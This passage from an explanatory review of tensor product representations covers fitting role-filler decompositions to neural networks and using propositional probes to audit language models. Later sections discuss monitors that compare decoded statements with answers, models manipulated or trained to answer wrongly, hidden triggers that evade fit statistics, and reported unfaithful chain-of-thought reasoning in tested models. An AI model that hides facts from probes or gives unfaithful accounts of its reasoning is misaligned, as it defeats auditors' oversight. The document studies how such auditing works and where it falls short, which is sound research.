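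The reversing GRU that McCoy and colleagues analysed is a closer match. Its hidden state also has 64 numbers, and 26 letters in six positions give 156 letter-position pairs, too many for all of them to have perpendicular directions. But bidirectional TPRs fitted it almost perfectly. This makes it more likely that DISCOVER would work on the networks of Csordás and colleagues, but testing this directly would require fitting TPRs to those networks on sequences of up to nine tokens.

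### Circles and other curves

The linear representation hypothesis often comes with a further assumption, that each feature has only one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues challenged this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025). Their best-known example is the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. A simple version gives day $k$ the vector

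$$f_k=\bigl(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\bigr).$$

The first coordinate is the same for days 1 and 6, and neither coordinate alone keeps the days in their circular order. According to Csordás and colleagues, Chris Olah replied that the idea of features as directions matters more than the assumption that each feature is one-dimensional.

A TPR can fit the seven days of the week as points on a circle, because a filler vector can have any number of dimensions and DISCOVER learns a separate one for each day. Continuous quantities are harder, because a fit with a separate vector for each hour gives no prediction for half past two. McCoy and colleagues note that the TPR formalism allows continuous fillers and roles, but they used only discrete ones.

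They suggest extending DISCOVER to structures in which a role holds a weighted blend of several fillers. But a blend alone wouldn't reproduce the circle. The average of the vectors for Monday and Thursday lies at about 0.22 of the radius from the centre, while a time halfway between them should lie on the circle. The filler would have to be a function of the quantity, such as $f(\theta)=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, which the TPR then binds to a role in the usual way.

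The same approach could extend to concept manifolds, which are curves or surfaces whose points represent different values of a concept. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ask a related question in their title, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* An SAE builds vectors from separate directions, so it might split one smooth quantity into many features. A TPR with a continuous filler could represent that quantity as a single filler, and $W$ could stretch or rotate the curve differently for each role.

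The decomposition could not handle a curve that changes with the rest of the sentence. If the vector for an animal's size followed one curve for *mouse* and an unrelated one for *elephant*, size and animal would not make separate contributions. The analyst would have to combine them into one filler and give up part of the decomposition.

Continuous fillers would also make it easier to fit a TPR for the wrong reason. With enough filler dimensions, each role could have its own unrelated curve, just as a discrete TPR can turn into a lookup table. One could test for this by withholding a range of values from only one role, such as afternoon departure times but not afternoon arrival times, and checking whether the fitted TPR predicts the withheld cases.

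### When a richer role scheme imitates a simpler one

Bidirectional roles can also fit a network that uses only left-to-right roles. For lists of up to six letters, DISCOVER only has to give one vector to all six roles with no letters before them, another to all five roles with one letter before them, and so on. The 21 roles then share six vectors, and the number of letters that come after a letter has no effect on its role vector.

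McCoy and colleagues therefore take a good fit to show that the TPR captures the information in the target network, but not that the network makes every distinction in the role scheme. In the 2018 study, for example, the extra distinctions in bidirectional roles were almost unnecessary for networks that reversed strings, but not for those that interleaved them.

The remedy that McCoy and colleagues propose is to pare down a successful model until removing anything else would reduce its accuracy. They did not do this, because they wanted to know whether any TPR fits, rather than which one. One way to carry it out would be:

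1. Fit the rich scheme and measure substitution accuracy on new inputs.
2. Make two roles share a vector, or remove one of the distinctions in the scheme, and fit the model again.
3. Keep the simpler version if accuracy falls by no more than it varies between training runs.
4. Repeat until every further simplification lowers accuracy.

Merging roles and checking whether substitution accuracy changes would be especially useful for GPT-OSS's arithmetic roles, which record the operators that have appeared so far. If merging roles that differ only in their operators didn't change accuracy, the distinction would come from the researchers' scheme, not the model. But because the procedure relies on substitution accuracy, it could also remove information that GPT-OSS stores but doesn't need for the task being tested.

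Paring down can't separate role schemes that make the same distinctions under different names. Zhang and McCoy's sequences always contain six numbers, so the first from the left is always the sixth from the right. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles are therefore interchangeable, and more sequences of the same length couldn't show which end the network counts from. The analyst has to change the inputs, here by varying their length.

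### Different vectors with the same fit

Even when the roles are right, the fitted filler and role vectors are not unique. One can multiply every filler by an invertible matrix $A$ and every role by an invertible matrix $B$, then change $W$ to undo the effect:

$$W'=W(B\otimes A)^{-1}, \qquad W'\,\mathrm{vec}\bigl(Af\,(Br)^\top\bigr)=W\,\mathrm{vec}(fr^\top).$$

For every input, the new model gives exactly the same vector as the original, but its fillers may look quite different. In the earlier example, *cats* = (2, 1) and *dogs* = (0, 3) had a dot product of 3, which suggested some similarity. A suitable $A$ turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose dot product is 0.

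Similar filler vectors from DISCOVER therefore don't show that a network treats two words as similar. The same freedom can stretch a circle of days into an ellipse. It also applies to the square vectors that Lee and colleagues learned for Othello, so their comparison with probes of a random encoding is important. The complete contribution of a filler-role pair, $W\,\mathrm{vec}(f\otimes r)$, doesn't change under these transformations, so it is a safer basis for comparing fits.

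### Why a fit does not identify the binding operation

The tensor product contains every product of a filler entry and a role entry. Any binding operation that only adds up such products is therefore a linear function of the tensor product, so $W$ can reproduce it.

Take the filler (2, 1) and the role (1, 3). Their tensor product, written out row by row, is (2, 6, 1, 3). The VSA called Multiply-Add-Permute binds them by multiplying matching entries, and holographic reduced representations bind them by circular convolution. Both results come from the same four numbers:

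$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\6\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\6\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\7\end{pmatrix}.$$

For vectors with two entries, elementwise multiplication keeps two of the four products in the tensor product and discards the rest, while circular convolution adds them in pairs. Binary spatter codes, a type of vector symbolic architecture (VSA), bind strings of bits with XOR, which becomes elementwise multiplication if 0 and 1 are written as 1 and −1. Since the map $W$ from the tensor product to the bound vector is linear, it can also be applied after adding up all the pairs, so the equivalence holds for whole structures.

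Codes that finish by keeping only the sign of each entry, like those in the hyperdimensional probe, are an exception. Taking the sign isn't linear, so the equivalence holds for the sum before that step but is generally only approximate afterwards.

McCoy and colleagues don't regard the ambiguity as a problem, because their hypothesis concerns multiplying fillers by roles and adding the results, which all these schemes do. The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to predict how a network will fail, since schemes that compress the products lose information in different ways. One could narrow the choice by fitting each binding operation separately with a similar number of adjustable values. This may not be decisive, because in the 2018 experiments entry-by-entry multiplication with 60-number vectors fitted a network that reverses sequences almost as well as the tensor product did. Longer sequences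 and withheld pairs would make the comparison more demanding.

### Diagnosing a doubtful fit

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Every role scheme fits badly, but the network performs well | Missing roles, or elements that don't contribute separately | Learn the roles; check whether the same replacement has the same effect in different inputs |
| Substitution works, but linear probes fail on items the decoder writes late | Positions stored at different scales | Use a probe that removes each item before reading the next |
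| $R^2$ is high, but later items come out wrong | Small contributions lost in the squared error | Score each position separately and give small contributions more weight |
| $R^2$ is low, but substitution works | Variation that the task doesn't require | Add the unexplained part from another input and check the output |
| Familiar pairs fit well, but withheld pairs fail | A lookup table in the fit or in the network | Use smaller vectors or a penalty, then withhold pairs again |
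| Two role schemes fit equally well | One imitates the other, or the inputs don't separate them | Merge roles and refit; vary the length or structure of the inputs |
| Filler vectors differ between training runs | $W$ compensates for the difference | Compare the complete contributions of role-filler pairs |
| Several binding operations fit equally well | All are special cases of the same formula | Compare restricted fits on longer inputs and withheld pairs |

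## Using recovered structure to check a model

An auditor may want to know what a model has understood from its input and whether its answer agrees with that. A list of active concepts often isn't enough to tell. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a model in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Role-filler structure also shows how the concepts are arranged, so the auditor can compare a full statement with the model's answer.

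Chalmers argues that the auditor also needs to know the model's attitude to a statement. A model might believe that lenders often refuse a certain group of people without having this as a goal. He proposes a "thought log" that would record both beliefs and goals, such as the goal of winning a game of chess and the judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain move will win it. A TPR could in principle store the attitude as an outer role around a whole statement, just as it can store which clause a word belongs to. But the fits to language models cover only the content of the input, so they provide no evidence that models store goals this way.

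### From words to statements

Early probes tested candidate statements one at a time. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used small worlds such as a row of beakers. They turned each candidate statement into a sentence about one beaker, encoded the sentence, and compared the encoding with the model's vectors for that beaker. However, the number of candidates grows quickly. With 50 names and 20 countries, there are 1,000 possible statements about who lives where, but only 70 words to recognise.

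Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, therefore recognised the words first and paired them afterwards. They studied Tulu-2-13b, a model with 40 layers, using texts about people who each have a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Their method has three steps:

1. A separate linear probe for names, countries, occupations and foods goes through the text token by token. Each possible value has its own direction, which is the average vector for that value minus the average over all values of the same kind. The probe picks the value with the highest dot product, or none if every score is below a threshold.
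2. For each country, occupation or food, the method measures how strongly its token is bound to each name and picks the best match.
3. The pair becomes a statement, such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru). The relation follows from the kind of word, since a country can only be where someone lives.

The second step depends on the binding subspace, the part of the vectors that contains the matching tags. The earlier study of binding IDs had estimated the difference between two tags, but hadn't shown which directions make a name's tag match a country's. To find them, Feng and colleagues took a text about two people and moved their tags to the midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then considered small changes $x$ to a name's vector and $y$ to a country's vector, with opposite changes to the other pair. If $x$ and $y$ match, the average probability of a correct answer, $F(x,y)$,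 rises above 0.5. The second derivative

$$H=\nabla_x\nabla_y F$$

measures this effect for every combination of directions. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120 and used them to score how well two tokens match.

Swapping only these 50 dimensions between two names swapped their countries in the model's answers. The swap also worked with a third person, although the researchers had found the dimensions using texts about two people. Distributed alignment search, trained on the same kind of text, found a subspace that could be used to swap the countries of the first and second people, but not those of the second and third.

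### How accurate the statements were

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. Another language model had written the stories from the same kind of facts as the templates, and each test text contained six facts about two people. For comparison, they also asked Tulu about each fact directly.

The table gives the fraction of texts for which all six statements were right and, after the slash, the average overlap. Overlap is the number of statements in both the decoded and true sets, divided by the number in either. If one of the six pairings is wrong, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

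| Setting | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 / 0.78 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| Templates, misleading instruction | 0.07 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Stories, misleading instruction | 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, misleading instruction | 0.06 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.68 |

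When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, overlap on the templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33, the score for three right statements and three wrong ones. The word probes still detected almost every name, country, occupation and food, so the drop measures what the pairing adds to a list of concepts.

Most of the errors on the stories seem to come from recognising the words. The food probe found the right foods in 85% of the English stories and 58% of the Spanish ones. If the four word probes made independent errors, all four would be right in about 68% of the English stories and 35% of the Spanish ones, before any pairing.

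### When the statements and the answer disagree

The first kind of manipulation adds an instruction to the text to push the model towards wrong answers. The model's accuracy fell sharply, while the probes did about as well as before. In the second, Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. It then got every answer wrong, but the probes still recovered most of the facts.

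Feng and colleagues conclude that the model often represents its input faithfully but gives answers that don't match it. This is less surprising for the misleading instruction, which doesn't change the facts in the text. An auditor who has the text could also get those facts by reading it, but the probes help locate the failure. If the decoded statement is right and the answer is wrong, the model probably represented the fact correctly and then answered differently. If both are wrong, the model may have represented the text incorrectly.

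The third test measured gender bias, using texts that stated the genders of two people in stereotypically male or female occupations. Both the model's answers and the binding scores were more accurate when the facts fitted the stereotype, though the bias in the binding scores was much smaller. Some of the bias therefore affects how the model pairs people with attributes. When that pairing is wrong, the decoded statement and the answer can contain the same error, and a monitor that checks only for disagreement between them would miss it.

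The probes also did worse on the retrained model than on the original, with overlap falling from 0.78 to 0.68, possibly because retraining shifted the vectors the probes read. If so, an auditor would have to recheck the probes after every update to the model. All three tests put pressure on the model's answers, so they don't show how well the probes would work if training also rewarded the model for hiding facts from the probes.

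The method also works less well with larger groups. With three people, the binding scores didn't clearly separate the second from the third, even though exchanging the subspace had worked for both. Feng and colleagues think their 50 directions may include some unrelated to binding or leave out some that are involved in it.

### Several relations and changing facts

These probes identify the relation by the kind of word, which fails when two relations take the same kind. For example, if Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, both attributes are cities. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts like this in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They numbered the people and the relations by order of first appearance in the text, then looked for directions in each attribute's vector that predict the two numbers. Two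 to five directions were enough for a near-perfect fit. The attributes formed a grid when plotted along the two strongest directions, with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the models use this grid by moving an attribute's vector across it and recording the score the model gave that attribute as the answer. The score was highest inside the correct cell and fell as the vector moved away from the centre. Perturbing the vectors along these directions also made the models answer wrongly, while perturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

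An auditor can use this to distinguish between "comes from" and "lives in". But a cell identifies a relation only by its position, such as "second relation of the first person", so the auditor still has to check the text to see which relation came second. Recovering a relation's index is also easier than recovering its meaning, especially in a long document that introduces relations in no clear order.

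Facts that change are even harder to recover. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-70B on texts in which people move objects between boxes. Probes of the final token's vectors could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes. The model may work out the contents of a box only when asked about it, or store the information across many tokens. Either way, an auditor can't expect to read the whole current state from one vector. Accuracy can mislead here too, because each box contains at most three of 100 objects, so a probe that always reports an object as absent would usually be right.

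### Building the structure in

Designers can avoid some of this analysis by giving a network explicit filler and role vectors from the start. In 2018, Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues built a recurrent network of this kind that answers questions about short passages. For each word, the network chooses a filler and a role from two learned sets and binds them with a tensor product. Its reported accuracy was comparable to that of a leading system of the time. Many of the learned roles corresponded to grammatical categories, such as determiners and question words, although the training data had no grammatical labels. The roles still had no names, so the researchers had to interpret them by comparing them with the output of a part-of-speech tagger.

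Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues added role vectors to the attention step of a transformer in 2019. Their network set a new record on a collection of school-level mathematics problems. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues adapted the design to summarising text and reported better summaries than a standard transformer produced. They also found more information about sentence structure in the role vectors. In these cases, the built-in structure reduced performance little or not at all, and sometimes improved it.

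Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, observe that earlier networks of this kind were applied almost entirely to language and mathematics, and relied on highly structured tasks to guide their learning. They give two reasons. The first is that only scattered points in the vector space are exact TPRs, so networks have to learn to produce exactly those points. The second is that some material doesn't divide neatly into fillers and roles, such as idioms, whose meaning doesn't follow from their words.

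Their alternative, called Soft TPR, accepts any vector that is close to an exact TPR. They applied it to images, where a role is a property such as floor colour and a filler is a value such as magenta. They trained the network on pairs of images that differ in some known properties, which requires less labelling than naming every property of every image. Sun and colleagues report that the network separated the properties better than the leading methods that give each property its own block of numbers. It also learned faster, and later tasks needed fewer examples. The relaxed form makes auditing less exact, though, because unbinding a vector that is only close to a TPR returns only approximately the right filler.

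None of the seven language models that McCoy and colleagues analysed has tensor products built in. The public can't easily tell whether the largest commercial models have them, because their developers publish few design details. Even a built-in role vector would not guarantee a complete audit, because a large network could still pass information through vectors that don't use the roles.

### What an audit by decomposition would need

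An auditor can't tell from a fitted TPR alone whether a model has misread a particular sentence, because DISCOVER computes the fitted vector from the correct words. To check one response, the auditor has to unbind the model's actual vector and recover the words from it. Zhang and McCoy did this with their constructed probes, which averaged 91.5% accuracy per position on sequences of six numbers. If the errors were independent, the probes would recover the entire sequence about 59% of the time.

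The auditor also needs the model's weights, or at least its internal vectors and permission to change them. Outside auditors of a closed model would depend on the developer for this access. They would also have to write some of the software themselves, because McCoy and colleagues had released only part of their code when the August 2026 preprint appeared and were waiting for an employer's approval to release the rest.

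The need for a role hypothesis is a greater obstacle, because auditors often look for behaviour nobody anticipated. Chalmers calls the method of Feng and colleagues promising but "far from open-ended", since it can output only statements built from its lists of words and relations. Sparse autoencoders find concepts without such lists, so he suggests combining them with binding probes to find which concepts belong together. Auditors would then not have to list the concepts in advance, but they would still have to specify the possible relations.

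The test inputs must cover the behaviour under audit. A decomposition fitted to sentences about occupations is little evidence of how the model represents a contract or an email. The word-by-word analysis of GPT-OSS took over 3,000 hours of computing for six narrow tasks, so an audit of a general assistant would have to select a few behaviours where confusing roles would do harm, such as mixing up the sender and recipient of a payment.

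An audit should also include a positive control, a case where the auditor knows that the model has the information. For example, *Before the Choice* (2026) looked for signs that a model represents the outcomes of actions it hasn't chosen, and its main test came out negative. Follow-up checks found that linear probes could read which action the model had chosen, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, but were poor at recovering the arbitrary label attached to an action. A probe that can't recover the label of the chosen action can't provide evidence about the unchosen one. The follow-up was exploratory, but the point applies to any failed search for a role-filler pair.

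### What the error rates leave unchecked

The edits to GPT-OSS succeeded about 90% of the time. Suppose an auditor edits 1,000 constituents to find out which ones the model ignores, and the model ignores 50 of them. Those 50 edits fail, and so do about 95 of the other 950, because the method fails one time in ten. Only about a third of the 145 failed edits involve constituents the model ignores. One failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a constituent, and the auditor would need to repeat the edit with different words and sentences.

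Small samples add to the uncertainty. Even if all 100 examples of one kind of edit succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, which could matter for a system that handles thousands of payments a day. The 90% is also an average over edits that the researchers designed for tasks they understood, so the success rate for other behaviour may differ.

An $R^2$ of 0.60, slightly below the lowest value among the language models of Zhang and McCoy, leaves 40% of the variance unexplained. This matters most for rare events. Suppose that one input in 100 contains a trigger that moves the vector by as much as the typical distance between a vector and the average. Its share of the total variance is about

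$$0.01\times 0.99\times 1^2\approx 0.01 .$$

A formula could miss the trigger completely and still have an $R^2$ of 0.99. An $R^2$ of 0.60 leaves enough unexplained variance for about 40 such triggers. High substitution accuracy wouldn't rule them out either, unless the test inputs included them.

The published accuracies also let us roughly estimate how often propositional probes would raise false alarms. On ordinary English stories, the model answered all the questions correctly 93% of the time, and the probes recovered all six statements 55% of the time, so the model was right and the probes were wrong on at least 38% of the stories. A monitor that raised an alarm at every disagreement would therefore go off on at least 380 of 1,000 harmless texts. If ten more texts contained a manipulation, the real alarms would be hard to find among the false ones. Checking only the statements that matter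 for a decision would help, as would better word probes, since failures to recognise words seem to cause most of the errors.

### What developers use instead

Published audits of the newest models include behavioural tests, which avoid most of these requirements. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5 found that the model's written reasoning was sometimes unfaithful, meaning it misrepresented how the model reached its answer. *Value Leakage* uses a similar approach to study how a model's own values influence its answers. It changes the prompt in a controlled way, then checks whether the answer shifts and whether the reasoning mentions the influence. It found unfaithful reasoning in all the models tested.

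Written reasoning appeals to auditors because it already consists of statements and often mentions goals and probabilities. Chalmers objects that it can be false and is likely to leave out much of what happens inside the model. Behavioural tests can sometimes reveal a false account through a controlled change, but they don't locate the information the model used. A reliable way to decode statements from the vectors would be most useful here, because an auditor could compare the decoded statements with both the written reasoning and the answer.

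It is unclear whether any developer has used role-filler decomposition to audit a released model. The published demonstrations cover small worlds with known facts, but an auditor of written reasoning would need to decode plans and motives, and nobody has reliable labels for those to train a probe on.
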